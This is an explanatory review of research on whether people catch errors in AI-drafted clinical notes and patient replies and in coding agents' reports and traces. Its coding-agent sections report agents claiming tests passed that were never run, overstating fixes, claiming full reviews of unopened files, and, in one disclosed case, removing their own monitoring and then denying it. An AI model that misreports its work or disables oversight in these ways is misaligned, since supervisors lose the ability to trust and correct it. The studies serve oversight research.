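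Raka and colleagues point out that relying on review assumes that reviewers are good at it and actually do it, and they say that the published evidence establishes neither. Review can help. In research summarised in *For the record*, human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes from speech-recognition software from 63.6 per cent to 7.8 per cent. But that software transcribes speech, so its mistakes often show up as words that don't fit. An AI scribe summarises, and a summary can omit a finding without containing any word that looks wrong. *For the record* also reports that omissions may be particularly hard to spot, and that clinicians in simulations needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft. At that rate, a doctor who sees 20 patients a day would spend an hour and a half editing.

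### The experiment nobody has done

As of late 2026, no published study appears to have tested how well doctors who use AI scribes remember their patients later, or counted how many of a scribe's errors they catch from memory. Researchers have planted errors in AI-drafted replies to patients' messages, but that is a different task. Raka and colleagues propose training students with simulations that contain planted errors, and say no study has measured whether trainees catch errors in the notes they sign.

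An AI scribe stops the doctor both typing during the visit and composing the note, and a suitable experiment would have to separate the effects of these two changes. Doctors would see actors playing patients and would type during only some of the visits. After half the visits of each kind, they would write a short assessment before seeing the AI's draft. After the rest, they would spend the same few minutes reading the draft. The researchers would take away everything the doctors had written, so that nobody could find errors just by comparing it with the draft. Then the doctors would correct and sign the drafts. Some drafts would contain an invented finding, a reversed negative or an omission, and others would be accurate, to show how often doctors change something that was right.

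The actors could also wince or pick at a sleeve at set moments, to test whether doctors who aren't typing notice more. A month later, the researchers would ask the doctors what they remembered about each patient, first without the note and then with it.

If writing an assessment improves doctors' ability to catch errors by about 0.4 standard deviations, the usual size of the generation effect on memory, the experiment would need about 50 doctors for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. This assumes that each doctor works under every condition and that each doctor's scores are moderately consistent across conditions. If each condition had a separate group of doctors, each group would need about 100.

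Yale already had most of what such an experiment would need, including the actors, the recordings, the AI notes and a class of students who wrote their own notes first. The researchers would also have needed to plant some errors, take back the students' notes before the second round and have half the class start from the AI's draft.

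## Doctors checking AI-drafted replies to patients

Researchers have also planted errors in AI-drafted replies to patients' messages, which doctors approve. Many clinics let patients write to their doctor through a website or app called a patient portal. Doctors and nurses used to write all the replies. By 2025, more than 100 health systems were using AI to help with these messages, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. The doctor still reads the message and can open the patient's chart before editing the draft, sending it unchanged or starting again.

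A doctor checking an AI-drafted reply has less contact with the case than one signing an AI scribe's note, because she hasn't just talked to the patient. The reply also involves a medical decision, such as what to tell someone with a swollen leg, so an AI that drafts it takes over some of the deciding as well as the writing.

### Four planted errors

In 2025 Joshua Biro and colleagues published a simulation in *npj Digital Medicine* with 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinical sites around Baltimore and Washington. Each physician reviewed 18 patient messages with AI-written drafts, editing the drafts as they saw fit before "sending" them. Four drafts contained errors:

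- a typo in the name of a medication
- out-of-date advice about Covid-19 vaccination
- a failure to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot
- a reply that treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug

For each error, 13 to 15 of the 20 physicians failed to make a proper correction, according to a summary by epocrates, a reference service for clinicians. Fifteen missed the error involving ketoacidosis. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that the average physician missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts and only one physician addressed all four.

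Between 35 and 45 per cent of the physicians (seven to nine people) sent each faulty draft unedited. At least 13 missed each error, so between four and eight must have edited the draft without correcting the error. Editing is weak evidence that a doctor has checked a draft, as it is with AI scribes' notes.

Afterwards, 95 per cent of the physicians called the drafts helpful, 90 per cent trustworthy and 75 per cent safe to use, though all but one had sent at least one reply containing an error.

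Biro and colleagues suggested that the physicians' vigilance slipped because most of the drafts were fine, and they also mentioned automation bias. More than a fifth of the drafts in the simulation were faulty, so doctors might check a more reliable AI's drafts even less carefully. On the other hand, the patients were fictitious, so the physicians had no memories of earlier visits to draw on and may have taken less care than they would at work.

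### What the doctors might have written themselves

All 20 physicians worked from drafts, so these results do not show that they missed errors because they had stopped writing. A doctor who writes her own reply can also mistake ketoacidosis for a stomach bug. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* describes a study by Kaur and colleagues in which health professionals rated ten replies from the early model GPT-3.5 and ten from doctors. The accuracy ratings did not differ significantly.

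Writing the reply herself may have helped a physician avoid some of the planted errors more than others. She probably would not have made that typo, though she might have made others. If she didn't know that the vaccination guidance had changed, she would have given the same outdated advice. Writing seems most likely to have helped with the sick child, because without a draft she would have had to work out what was causing the symptoms before anything suggested a stomach bug.

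Researchers could make the missing comparison by randomly assigning physicians to write replies or edit drafts, using the same messages and charts, and counting how many in each group sent the child for urgent care. A third group could write a one-line answer before seeing the draft, to show whether forming a view is enough without writing the whole reply. The groups would have to be much larger than Biro's. If 75 per cent of physicians missed the ketoacidosis with a draft and 50 per cent without one, the experiment would need nearly 60 physicians in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference from that message alone.

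The closest published comparison, *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*, concerns summaries of hospital stays. Residents (doctors in specialist training) edited some summaries written by AI and others written by physicians. They made over 20 per cent fewer edits to the AI summaries, although these were 25 per cent longer. Senior physicians rated the two groups about equal overall after editing. The AI-drafted summaries were more complete but contained slightly more false or garbled statements, most of them minor.

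This suggests that summaries edited from an AI's draft may contain a few more false statements than those edited from a colleague's draft, but omit less. The comparison cannot show what the residents would have gained by writing the summaries themselves, because they were editing somebody else's text in both cases.

### Proofreading one's own writing

There is also reason to think doctors might catch more errors in text they didn't write, because people often find it hard to see mistakes in something they have just written. In *The generation effect in reading and proofreading*, Daneman and Stainton (1993) tested this by having people spend 30 minutes writing an essay on student life. Twenty minutes later, the participants proofread one of three texts: their own essay, somebody else's they had never seen, or somebody else's after studying an error-free version of it.

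Participants found fewer errors in their own essays than in unfamiliar ones. In a typical error, "The best part of student like is socializing", a writer who knows the intended word may read "like" as "life". But participants who had studied a correct version of another person's essay found more errors in it than those who had not seen it before. After a second experiment, in which participants waited two weeks before proofreading, Daneman and Stainton concluded that writers probably do worse on their own text because they know it extremely well, not because they wrote it.

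In a later experiment, reported in *Is Familiarity the All-Purpose Reading Tool?*, 36 people searched for a target letter in an essay they had written and in one by another participant. They missed fewer letters in their own. This makes it harder to argue that people simply pay less attention to their own writing, although searching for a letter, unlike proofreading, doesn't require judging whether a word is right.

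The example from the 1993 study is a slip in wording. Catching an error about a patient depends more on what the reader knows. If a draft tells a patient to keep taking a blood thinner that she stopped in March, a doctor who remembers that she stopped it will probably notice the error, whoever wrote the draft. But a doctor who believes the patient still takes it won't find the error by rereading her own reply. A second reader who knows the facts would be more useful.

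Writing the reply herself could still help the doctor by making her look up facts she doesn't know. To write down a dose, she has to know it or find it in the chart, whereas a doctor editing a draft can keep the AI's number without checking it. This benefit differs from the generation effect because it comes from looking up the information, not from remembering the words better.

The mistyped medication in Biro's simulation should have been fairly easy for the physicians to catch, because it was a surface error in text they had not written. At least 13 of them still left it uncorrected. The simulation had no comparison group of physicians proofreading their own replies, so it is unclear whether this result is better or worse than doctors usually achieve.

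### False statements and harmful omissions

A doctor can see a false statement in the draft and question it, but she can notice an omission only if she knows the missing fact from another source, such as the patient's message, the chart, her memory or her medical training.

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, compared how well AI models that check clinical notes detect omissions and other errors. They made pairs of notes that were identical except that one had a fact removed, added or altered, and gave the models the consultation transcript to check against. Eight versions of the checker scored the flawed note below the correct one in 79 to 94 per cent of pairs when the error was an addition or alteration, but in only 50 to 63 per cent when it was an omission. Guessing would give 50 per cent.

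The checkers did better when they first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. But the most sensitive method flagged only 37 per cent of the notes with omissions, and 6 per cent of the correct notes.

Human readers may not have the same weakness. The physicians in Biro's simulation caught the omissions about as often as the false statements, between a quarter and a third of the time. But with 20 physicians and four errors, the simulation could easily have missed a difference. In at least one of the two clinical errors, the child's case, the draft also gave a wrong explanation as well as leaving out the right one, so the error was not purely an omission.

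The physicians could also read the patient's own message beside the draft, so they did not depend on the AI for the facts of the case. Fox and colleagues cite another study in which clinicians who had the source document found about half of the omissions. A reader without the source would presumably find far fewer. If the physicians had seen only an AI's summary of the message about the sick child, and it had mentioned the vomiting but not the constant thirst, they could not have discovered the thirst however carefully they read. A stomach bug would then have been a reasonable guess.

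Sometimes a fact missing from the AI's draft is also missing from the patient's message and the chart, because nobody has asked about it. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) calls omissions especially hard to address because busy clinicians have to go beyond the patient's message and think of other checklists unprompted.

### Drafts that answer where a doctor would ask

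Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* describes a case in which a 32-year-old woman taking a drug for acid reflux wrote that she was constantly nauseous. The AI's draft said the medication might require some changes to her diet. The physician's reply asked whether she could be pregnant. Nothing in the draft was obviously false, and a doctor who read it first might not have thought to ask about pregnancy.

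The example comes from *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026). The researchers collected 146,000 patient messages and clinicians' replies from a rural American hospital system. They used nearly all of these to train models, and tested the drafts on three sets totalling 700 messages. The table shows the proportion of replies that contained each element. The "standard" drafts came from three small models given minimal instructions, and the "retrained" drafts came from the same models after the researchers had trained them to write more like clinicians.

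| | Clinicians | Standard AI drafts | Retrained AI drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question about symptoms | 36% | 2% | 29% |
| Question about medication | 30% | 5% | 20% |
| Medical assessment | 34% | 89% | 28% |
| Treatment plan | 19% | 82% | 31% |

The standard drafts nearly always offered an explanation and hardly ever asked for more information. The gap between these drafts and the clinicians' replies may be somewhat smaller in everyday practice, because more than half of the clinicians' replies came from people who were paid to write ideal answers and had a list of elements to consider, including questions. The retrained drafts also show that AI can be trained to ask for more information.

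Seegmiller and colleagues then estimated how much editing the drafts would need, without having doctors edit them. A language model compared each draft with a clinician's reply to the same message and counted the additions and deletions needed to turn the draft into that reply. The best drafts, from Google's 2025 model Gemini 2.5 Pro, contained 43 per cent of what the clinician had written, but only 20 per cent of the draft matched anything in the clinician's reply. From these figures, the researchers estimated that the draft would save 26 per cent of the editing. The estimate treats deleting a sentence as the same amount of work as writing one, so it probably understates the saving.

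The other three-quarters of the work was not necessarily correcting errors. When the researchers used one clinician's reply as the draft for another, that draft saved only 24 per cent. Doctors evidently write quite different replies to the same message, many of which are presumably acceptable.

In practice, doctors who use a draft seem to keep much more of it than these estimates imply. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* studied a hospital where clinicians chose to start from the draft for 58 per cent of messages. Physicians who used more than a tenth of a draft kept, on average, 86 per cent of it. The two studies measured overlap differently, and doctors keep more of the drafts they consider good enough to use. Still, some of the gap is probably due to doctors accepting replies they would not have written. This is often harmless, but the patient may never be asked a question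 that the doctor would have included in their own reply.

Thorough editing would also take much of the time that drafts are supposed to save. Tim Burdick, a family physician who worked on the Dartmouth study, told the university that changing 75 per cent of a long draft may take a doctor more effort than writing the reply herself. He guessed that drafts become substantially useful once doctors edit less than 30 per cent of them. At the hospital where doctors kept most of the text, they wrote replies faster but took longer to read and act on messages, so they spent about as much time on their inboxes as before.

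## What coding agents leave out of reports on their own work

Programmers have long written short descriptions of their changes to a program so that colleagues can see what changed and why. When a programmer asks a coding agent, an AI system that can do programming work, to "fix the date bug", it reads and edits files, runs commands, and then writes the description itself. The programmer is now its supervisor. She can still read the changed code, run the program or open the log, but she did none of the work and may have been doing something else while the agent did it.

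Unlike an AI scribe, which documents a conversation the doctor took part in, a coding agent reports on its own work. Its supervisor would therefore learn of a mistake from an account written by the system that may have made it. Researchers have compared these reports with what the agents did. These comparisons measure what the reports contain, not whether supervisors who read them catch errors.

### Three records of one session

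*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) analyses 5,851 sessions in which programmers used coding agents on their own projects. The sessions contain 355,942 actions and come from SWE-chat, a public collection of sessions that developers agreed to share. Most of the developers used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

A session can leave three records. The plan is the agent's description of what it intends to do, in prose or as a task list. The log lists every action the agent took, such as reading a file or running a command. The report is the agent's final message to the user. The agent writes the plan and the report, but the software that runs the agent records the log automatically, so researchers can check the plan and the report against the log.

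To compare the records, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich sorted every planned step, logged action and reported claim into six types, such as reading, writing and running commands. They used a language model to pick out the plans and claims from the agents' prose.

Suppose an agent plans to read a settings file, edit the date parser, edit the settings page and run the tests. Its log shows 22 actions: 15 reads followed by seven edits. The agent then reports that it updated the date parser and the settings page and ran the tests, although it never ran them. The study's four measures would score this session as follows:

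| Measure | Formula | Example | Study average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | 1 − (logged actions mentioned ÷ all logged actions) | 1 − 2/22 = 0.91 | 0.906 |
| Recoverability | 2 × matches ÷ (actions guessed from the report + actions logged) | 2 × 2/(3 + 22) = 0.16 | 0.202 |
| Divergence | 1 − (steps shared by plan and log ÷ steps in plan) | 1 − 3/4 = 0.25 | 0.357 |
| Repair | (steps shared by report and plan − steps shared by report and log) ÷ claims in report | (3 − 2)/3 = 0.33 | 0.105 |

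Omission is the share of logged actions that no claim in the report refers to. The false claim about the tests does not affect this share.

To measure recoverability, a language model reads only the report and lists the types of action it implies. In the example, the model would list two edits and a command, but only the edits match the log. The formula is F1, a standard measure that penalises a list for both leaving out actions and including ones that never happened.

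The last two measures, divergence and the repair index, are based on the longest series of steps that appears in the same order in both records, ignoring anything in between. Divergence measures how much of the plan the agent failed to carry out in order. The repair index is positive when the report resembles the plan more than it resembles the work, as if the agent had patched over the difference.

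### What the reports left out

On average, reports mentioned 9.4 per cent of the logged actions. The median session had 59 actions and the median report made four claims. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich matched each claim to at most one action, so a report with four claims could cover no more than 7 per cent of a log with 59 actions, even if one claim was that the agent had modified 39 files. The 9.4 per cent figure mostly reflects how much shorter reports are than logs, and it understates coverage when one claim describes many actions.

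The recoverability score of 0.20 is an F1 score and not quite a share of the log, although Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich describe it as about a fifth. A list with no mistakes would score 0.20 if it covered only 11 per cent of the actions. The test was also easy in one respect, because the model had to name only the type of each action, not the file or command involved.

According to the abstract, neither figure depended on whether the session later needed human correction. The detailed results differ slightly, with omission 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code. This difference was statistically significant but small. The paper gives no direct test for recoverability. If reports are about equally thin whether or not the work was good, a supervisor can't treat a thin report as a sign of trouble.

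In the 2,646 sessions where the researchers could recover both a plan and a log, agents abandoned an average of 28 per cent of their planned steps. Sessions that diverged further from the plan were no more likely to need correction. This makes sense, because an agent that finds the bug in a different file than it expected should change its plan.

Reports did not generally resemble the agent's plan more than its log, and the median repair index, which compares the two resemblances, was zero. But the index rose as agents diverged further from their plans (correlation 0.55). Reports resembled the log when agents followed their plans, but resembled the abandoned plan when agents departed furthest from it. In those cases, a supervisor reading the report might wrongly think the agent had used its original approach.

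Part of this pattern follows from the formulas. If an agent carries out its whole plan in order, every planned step also appears in the log in that order. The report must then share with the log whatever it shares with the plan, so the repair index cannot be above zero. It can be positive only when the work diverges from the plan. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich showed that the lengths of the three records do not explain the result, but that does not rule out this effect of the formulas. They could have paired each plan and log with a report from an unrelated session to see how much of the correlation remained. Without such a comparison, the drift towards the plan is plausible, but its size is uncertain.

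### The fact-checking step that failed

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also tried to measure how many claims in the reports were unsupported. They settled 45 per cent of the claims with simple rules, such as checking whether a named file appeared in the log. For nearly all the rest, they used a language model to look for an action that supported each claim. They then judged 99 of the model-checked claims by hand, without seeing the model's verdicts.

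Of the 99 claims, the model accepted 66, and 36 passed the human check. The two results matched on 55 claims, which is not much better than chance (kappa 0.185, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). In 37 of the 44 disagreements, the model had accepted a claim that failed the human check.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich therefore conclude only that the true share of unsupported claims is probably higher than the model's figure of 35 per cent. The hand-checked sample can't provide a better estimate, because the researchers drew it only from claims that the rules had failed to settle and chose it to cover a range of verdicts. They kept the omission measure, reasoning that a lenient model would credit reports with mentioning more actions than they did. The step that picked out agents' plans passed a separate hand check.

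In two of the rejected claims, agents reported results without taking the actions that would produce them. One agent wrote "All tests pass", but every command in its log was a text search. Another reported creating a pull request (a proposal to merge changes into a project) when it had only inspected existing material.

### How often reports are wrong

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, looked for misreported progress in a larger collection of 20,574 sessions, which included most of SWE-chat. They used a language model to find episodes where a developer corrected or objected to something the agent had done. Two experts checked 200 of the records and judged 93 per cent genuine.

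Inaccurate self-reporting appeared in 22.6 per cent of the 16,118 episodes, which is a share of episodes, not sessions. Typically, an agent reported success too early. In one case, a developer asked an agent to check thoroughly that a task was complete and working, and the agent replied that all ten parts were in place. The developer then tried to add an IP address and got an error because the database lacked the necessary column.

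The share of episodes that involved inaccurate self-reporting rose between February 2025 and April 2026. Episodes of all kinds became less frequent over that period, so the higher share does not mean that agents misreported their work more often. When Tang and colleagues analysed code-editor and command-line sessions separately, the rise was not significant in either. Inaccurate self-reporting made up a larger share of episodes in command-line sessions, which were concentrated in the later months, so the changing mix of sessions may account for some of the increase.

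A more serious limitation for anyone studying supervision is that Tang and colleagues counted a false report only if the developer objected to it. Their figures omit false reports that the developer believed, as well as those where she fixed the code herself without objecting.

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by sampling reports from SWE-chat at random, whether or not anyone had complained. One researcher compared 435 reports with the records of the work, and another checked the judgements. Of these reports, 162 (37 per cent) contained at least one claim that the records contradicted or did not support. Some of these claims were minor. For example, one report gave a wrong count, but its comparison of directories was still usable.

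Yang and colleagues also classified 339 claims that agents had withdrawn or corrected after a user challenged them. In 69 per cent, the agent had overstated what its work achieved, often after doing some of the work properly. One agent added code to create missing database tables and reported that the tables would now exist. But the code discarded every instruction it was supposed to run, because each began with a comment. The user restarted the server and saw the same errors. Another agent reported that a fix was "deployed and healthy" when the health check had tested the previous version.

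These errors are hard to spot from the report because much of the surrounding evidence is real. The edit exists and the health check passed, but neither proves the claim. Resolving a disputed claim took a median of three more user messages and nearly six minutes of recorded agent time, and a few cases took much longer.

Agents sometimes also deny what they have done. OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that an agent had removed a program's monitoring and then "falsely claimed to the user that it had not removed the monitor", according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

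Automated checking may still be possible. It failed in Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's earlier study, but they used a small model from 2025. Yang and colleagues built a checker on the newer GPT-6 Astra and gave it their list of common reporting errors. It found 87 per cent of the unfaithful claims in their sample, and 91 per cent of the claims it flagged were unfaithful according to the team's own annotations. When they simply asked the same model to find unfaithful claims, it found 60 per cent.

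### Whether the important facts are missing

A good summary should omit most actions. A report that listed 15 file reads would bury the two edits that matter. The omission score would also be the same whether an agent left out a routine search or the deletion of a customer's data. To show that reports lack important information, researchers have to decide what is important without looking at the report, then check whether a reader could learn it from the report.

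In *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had an agent investigate each of 37 bugs from real software projects, fix it, test the fix and assess any remaining risk, reporting after every stage. A language model read the full record of the work, including the agent's reasoning, and wrote questions about facts such as failed attempts, decisions and risks. Another copy of the model then tried to answer them from different material.

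It scored 52.0 per cent across 4,799 questions with only the reports, 73.6 per cent with everything visible in the agent's terminal window, and 92.7 per cent with the full record. To find out whether the missing facts mattered, Xu and colleagues had two models independently label a sample of 200 questions as relevant or irrelevant to a supervisor's decisions. On the 125 questions that both models considered relevant, the scores were 55.3 per cent with the reports and 91.4 per cent with the full record. This gap of 36 points was only slightly smaller than the 41-point gap for all questions, so the reports left out more than trivia.

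In one case, an agent working on Django, a toolkit for building websites, found that its fix could cause a crash on sites with certain kinds of user account. If somebody changed their password and then visited from another device, the site might return an error instead of logging them out. The agent did not convey this in its reports, even though the user had asked it to assess the remaining risk.

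Two people examined a sample and estimated that between 55 and 59 per cent of the gap came from facts that the report mentioned but did not explain well enough to answer the question. For instance, one report mentioned a fake database program used in testing but left out what the two test scripts did. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's measure could count such an action as mentioned, so in this respect it makes reports look more informative than they are.

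Brevity was only part of the problem. When Xu and colleagues had a model rewrite some of the reports from the full record, the share of questions answered correctly rose from 67 to 75 per cent. The new reports were about the same length, so the originals could have included more of the useful facts.

The full record had a built-in advantage because the questions came from it. Xu and colleagues repeated the whole measurement with an unrelated model and found a similar gap, but this does not remove the advantage. More importantly, models both decided what a supervisor would need to know and did the reading. A human supervisor knows her project and might consider different facts important.

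Another way to test a missing fact's importance is to see whether supplying it changes what the supervisor does. Xu and colleagues tried this with a language model as the supervisor. The model's next instruction changed 19 percentage points more often when it was given a fact it could not have learned from the reports than when it was given one it could have. There was less evidence that the new instructions dealt with the particular fact supplied.

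### Work the agent never did

A log contains only the actions an agent took. If the agent skips a file it was supposed to check, the file does not appear in the log, and leaving it out of the report does not raise the omission score. Yet a supervisor deciding whether to trust a security review needs to know which files the agent skipped.

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked agents to review collections of files, including the code of a billing service and a set of mathematical proofs, and to describe the scope of their reviews. They planted between one and four defects in each collection. All the material was short enough for the models to process. An agent got credit for a file if it had seen even one line that appeared nowhere else.

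Agents left at least one file unopened in 68 per cent of 1,140 runs across 12 models. In 80 per cent of those incomplete reviews, they either claimed to have read everything or did not disclose that they had left files unopened.

| What the agent did and reported | Runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Saw part of every file | 366 | 32.4% |
| Skipped files and disclosed it | 152 | 76.8% |
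| Skipped files and did not mention it | 213 | 42.0% |
| Skipped files and claimed a full review | 409 | 58.2% |

Agents that disclosed a gap in their review missed the most defects, but their supervisors would have had a reason to look further. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed defects at 1.8 times the rate of agents that had opened every file. A supervisor who believed the claim would have been reassured about work that was often inadequate.

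The differences between the rows do not show how much harm skipping files caused, because the five collections varied in difficulty and in how often agents skipped files. Smyth and colleagues also made the tasks demanding, partly because simpler ones did not reliably produce false claims, so the rates are a poor guide to how often false claims occur in ordinary work. The experiment does show that some of the gaps that reports hide are important, because the researchers had decided in advance which defects a reviewer should find.

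Agents seem to be better at reporting damage they have caused. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (2026) describes 616 reports that agents wrote after damaging a database in trials. An automated check flagged 49 reports for missing or denying the change, but the researchers read these and found 23 accurate, leaving 26, or 4 per cent of the total. This is a minimum, because nobody reread the reports that had passed the check, and agents in another 123 damaging trials wrote no report, nearly always because they had run out of turns. Even so, it suggests that agents do not omit important facts indiscriminately. An agent can summarise a dropped table because the action is in its record, which has no entry for a file it never opened.

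### Facts an agent gives only when asked

Agents can often supply a missing fact when asked. In the experiment by Xu and colleagues, the agents correctly answered 93.6 per cent of the questions about their own work, although their reports supported only about half of the answers.

*A Concurrent Structured Record Mirrored the Prose It Accompanied* (2026) describes a similar result from an experiment by Huang and others (not the study that interviewed Toronto doctors). The researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-5.5 a log in which a first search had returned results but a second, broader one had not. The user's question needed the second search, so an accurate report would have said that the answer was not yet available. None of the model's 200 reports did. When told "Be honest in your response", the model mentioned the problem in nearly every report but still answered from the first search's results.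 When the researchers asked directly whether any results were missing, it identified the second search every time.

A supervisor could ask the same question after every task, but she would find it harder to ask about a problem as specific as the password crash in Django, because the report gave her no reason to suspect it.

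## Whether people catch agents' errors from traces and summaries

A supervisor with no reason for suspicion has to find an agent's errors in what it shows her. Most agents display a trace (their plans, actions, screenshots and short summaries) and finish with a report. In several recent experiments, researchers gave people faulty work by agents and counted how many errors they caught. The tasks, such as shopping online or writing code, were ones that people used to do themselves, often recording only the result. In these studies, the record comes from the agent and its software. None of the researchers compared supervisors who kept their own record with supervisors who did not, so the results show how well people check an agent's account but not what they lose by no longer writing one.

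### Following an agent on the web

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of Magentic-UI, a Microsoft system whose agent operates a web browser. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company. Magentic-UI's trace shows the agent's plan, a description of every action, and screenshots. Users can also watch the browser live, change the plan or take over.

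In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once. Leaving out attempts that ran out of time or hit technical trouble, the participant and the agent together got these results:

| Task | Wrong results |
|---|---|
| Put a Hawaiian pizza in an online shopping cart | 1 of 9 |
| List every tuna appetiser on a recipe website | 5 of 10 |
| Work out what a family would save with annual aquarium passes | 10 of 12 |

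In the one pizza failure, the participant had added garlic puffs and fries to the order. According to the trace, the agent had put three items in the cart. The participant read this and believed it, but the cart in the browser held only two.

The agent's errors in the aquarium task were harder to see. In six attempts, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the right answer. The agent also assumed the family did not live in Washington State, where residents can get a different price. Only two participants noticed this assumption, one because the agent raised it and the other because they happened to be watching at that moment.

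These figures count wrong results, including some where the participant saw a problem and let it pass. One participant noticed that the agent was not using the official website, which seemed to defeat the purpose, but decided to trust it anyway. Many found the trace long and repetitive, and several looked mainly at the final answer.

### Three ways to shorten a trace

For the second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues made three kinds of summary by hand. The flowchart showed the agent's main actions as linked boxes. The citation design was a short written justification of the answer, with links to the supporting screenshots. The specification listed the requirements for a correct answer, with a tick beside each one the agent had met, followed by the agent's assumptions. For the aquarium task, one requirement might be a price for each family member, and one assumption might be where the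 family lives.

Participants saw finished tasks and decided whether each answer was correct. They could always open the full trace as well.

| | Flowchart | Citation | Specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when the answer was wrong | 39% | 52% | 65% |
| Accuracy when the answer was right | 92% | 83% | 100% |
| Average time per task | 6.5 minutes | 6.5 minutes | 8.7 minutes |
| Average preference rank (1 is best, 4 is worst) | 2.75 | 2.17 | 2.08 |

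The specification did best, but each design was tested on a different set of three tasks, only two of which had wrong answers, so the flowchart may have had harder tasks. People also spent longest with the specification and went back to the full trace more often, and this extra checking may have helped as much as the specification's list did.

Participants who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent had gone about the task sensibly. One wrote that "the overall process looks quite reasonable" and that they might have done the same. Others pointed to supporting evidence. Participants judged wrong answers least accurately when they used the flowchart, which gave the most prominence to the process.

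But participants also used the process to find errors. The task required the agent to check whether the author of a review had a child, and one participant saw that it never did. Several participants felt lost when the specification separated the facts from the order of events. Participants liked the full trace least of the four displays, but those asked which display would best help them check an answer ranked it first on average.

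### An interface that made people surer

The final study tested a new interface, built around the specification, that linked each requirement and assumption to the relevant lines and screenshots in the trace. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this interface and four with the ordinary trace. Half the answers in each set were wrong. Participants could use the web freely but had a target of five minutes per task.

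Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report the results as Hedges' g, which is the difference between two averages in standard deviations, reduced slightly to correct for small samples. They treat 0.2 as a small effect, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large. For example, when participants accepted a wrong answer, their confidence averaged 4.82 out of 7 with the new interface and 3.64 with the ordinary trace. Dividing the 1.18-point difference by a standard deviation of about 1.35 gives 0.88, and the small-sample correction reduces that to 0.85.

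People who caught an error did so faster with the new interface, averaging 230 seconds instead of 271 (g = −0.65). Accuracy rose only from 73 to 77 per cent (g = 0.18), which the researchers did not consider meaningful. The large effect was a 0.85 rise in confidence among people who accepted a wrong answer.

The published percentages and averages also reveal how many judgements of each kind there were:

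| Participant's judgement | Ordinary trace: number (confidence) | New interface: number (confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected a wrong answer | 13 (3.54) | 13 (4.23) |
| Accepted a wrong answer | 11 (3.64) | 11 (4.82) |
| Accepted a right answer | 22 (5.05) | 24 (4.71) |
| Rejected a right answer | 2 (1.50) | 0 |

Participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface. The gain in accuracy came entirely from two right answers that people using the ordinary trace had rejected.

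The table also shows that, with the ordinary trace, participants felt less sure when they accepted a wrong answer than when they accepted a right one. A supervisor could therefore take a second look whenever she felt doubtful. With the new interface, participants were about equally confident in both cases, so doubt would no longer have helped them choose which answers to recheck.

These results come from a few dozen judgements by 12 people. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the time saved runs from −1.54 to 0.12, which includes no saving, and the interval for the rise in misplaced confidence only just excludes zero (0.01 to 1.88). Many participants also redid the task in the browser, which may have evened out their accuracy, though several said they would not do this in everyday life.

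The researchers suspect that the green ticks contributed to the false confidence. They based the ticks on the agent's trace, so participants saw a tick beside any requirement the agent wrongly claimed to have met.

### Explanations that hide errors

Two larger experiments tested more directly whether an explanation makes people worse at spotting errors. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) had people check answers that an AI had supposedly extracted from science news articles, of which 30 per cent on average were wrong. One group checked the answers against the full article, another against the three most relevant paragraphs, and a third against an explanation written by a language model.

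The paragraphs and the explanations both saved time. People given the paragraphs judged the answers about as accurately as those given the full article, but people given the explanations accepted more answers and detected fewer errors. The experimenters had told the model to justify each answer, right or wrong, though it sometimes objected to a wrong one. An AI asked to look for faults might have helped more, but an agent that reports success on its own work is usually arguing for that work, as the model was told to do here.

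Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) studied a more technical kind of summary in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*. An assertion is a line of code that states what must be true of a program's result, for instance that a list is in order and has no duplicates. Some researchers have proposed that people review AI-written code by reading assertions, since this is quicker than reading the whole program.

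The 86 programmers in the experiment judged 74 per cent of correct assertions accurately but only 49 per cent of incorrect ones, about the same as guessing. They were similarly confident in both cases. Plain-English explanations did not improve their accuracy overall. When the explanation did not match the assertion, their odds of judging correctly were about 40 per cent lower than with an accurate explanation, yet they were more confident than people who had no explanation (4.25 against 3.99 out of 5).

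Explanations that improve people's understanding of an agent's work may do little to help them catch its errors. *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026) describes a test in which 16 people used two versions of a spreadsheet agent. One made all its changes and then summarised them, and the other paused to explain each step. After using the second version, participants gave much fuller accounts of what the agent had done. But they found only 2.12 problems per session, against 1.75 with the first version, including some that the tool itself flagged, and they met about the same share of the task's requirements (53 per cent, against 50). One participant trusted the step-by-step version more and therefore felt less need to check it thoroughly.

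### Silent defects in code that passed its checks

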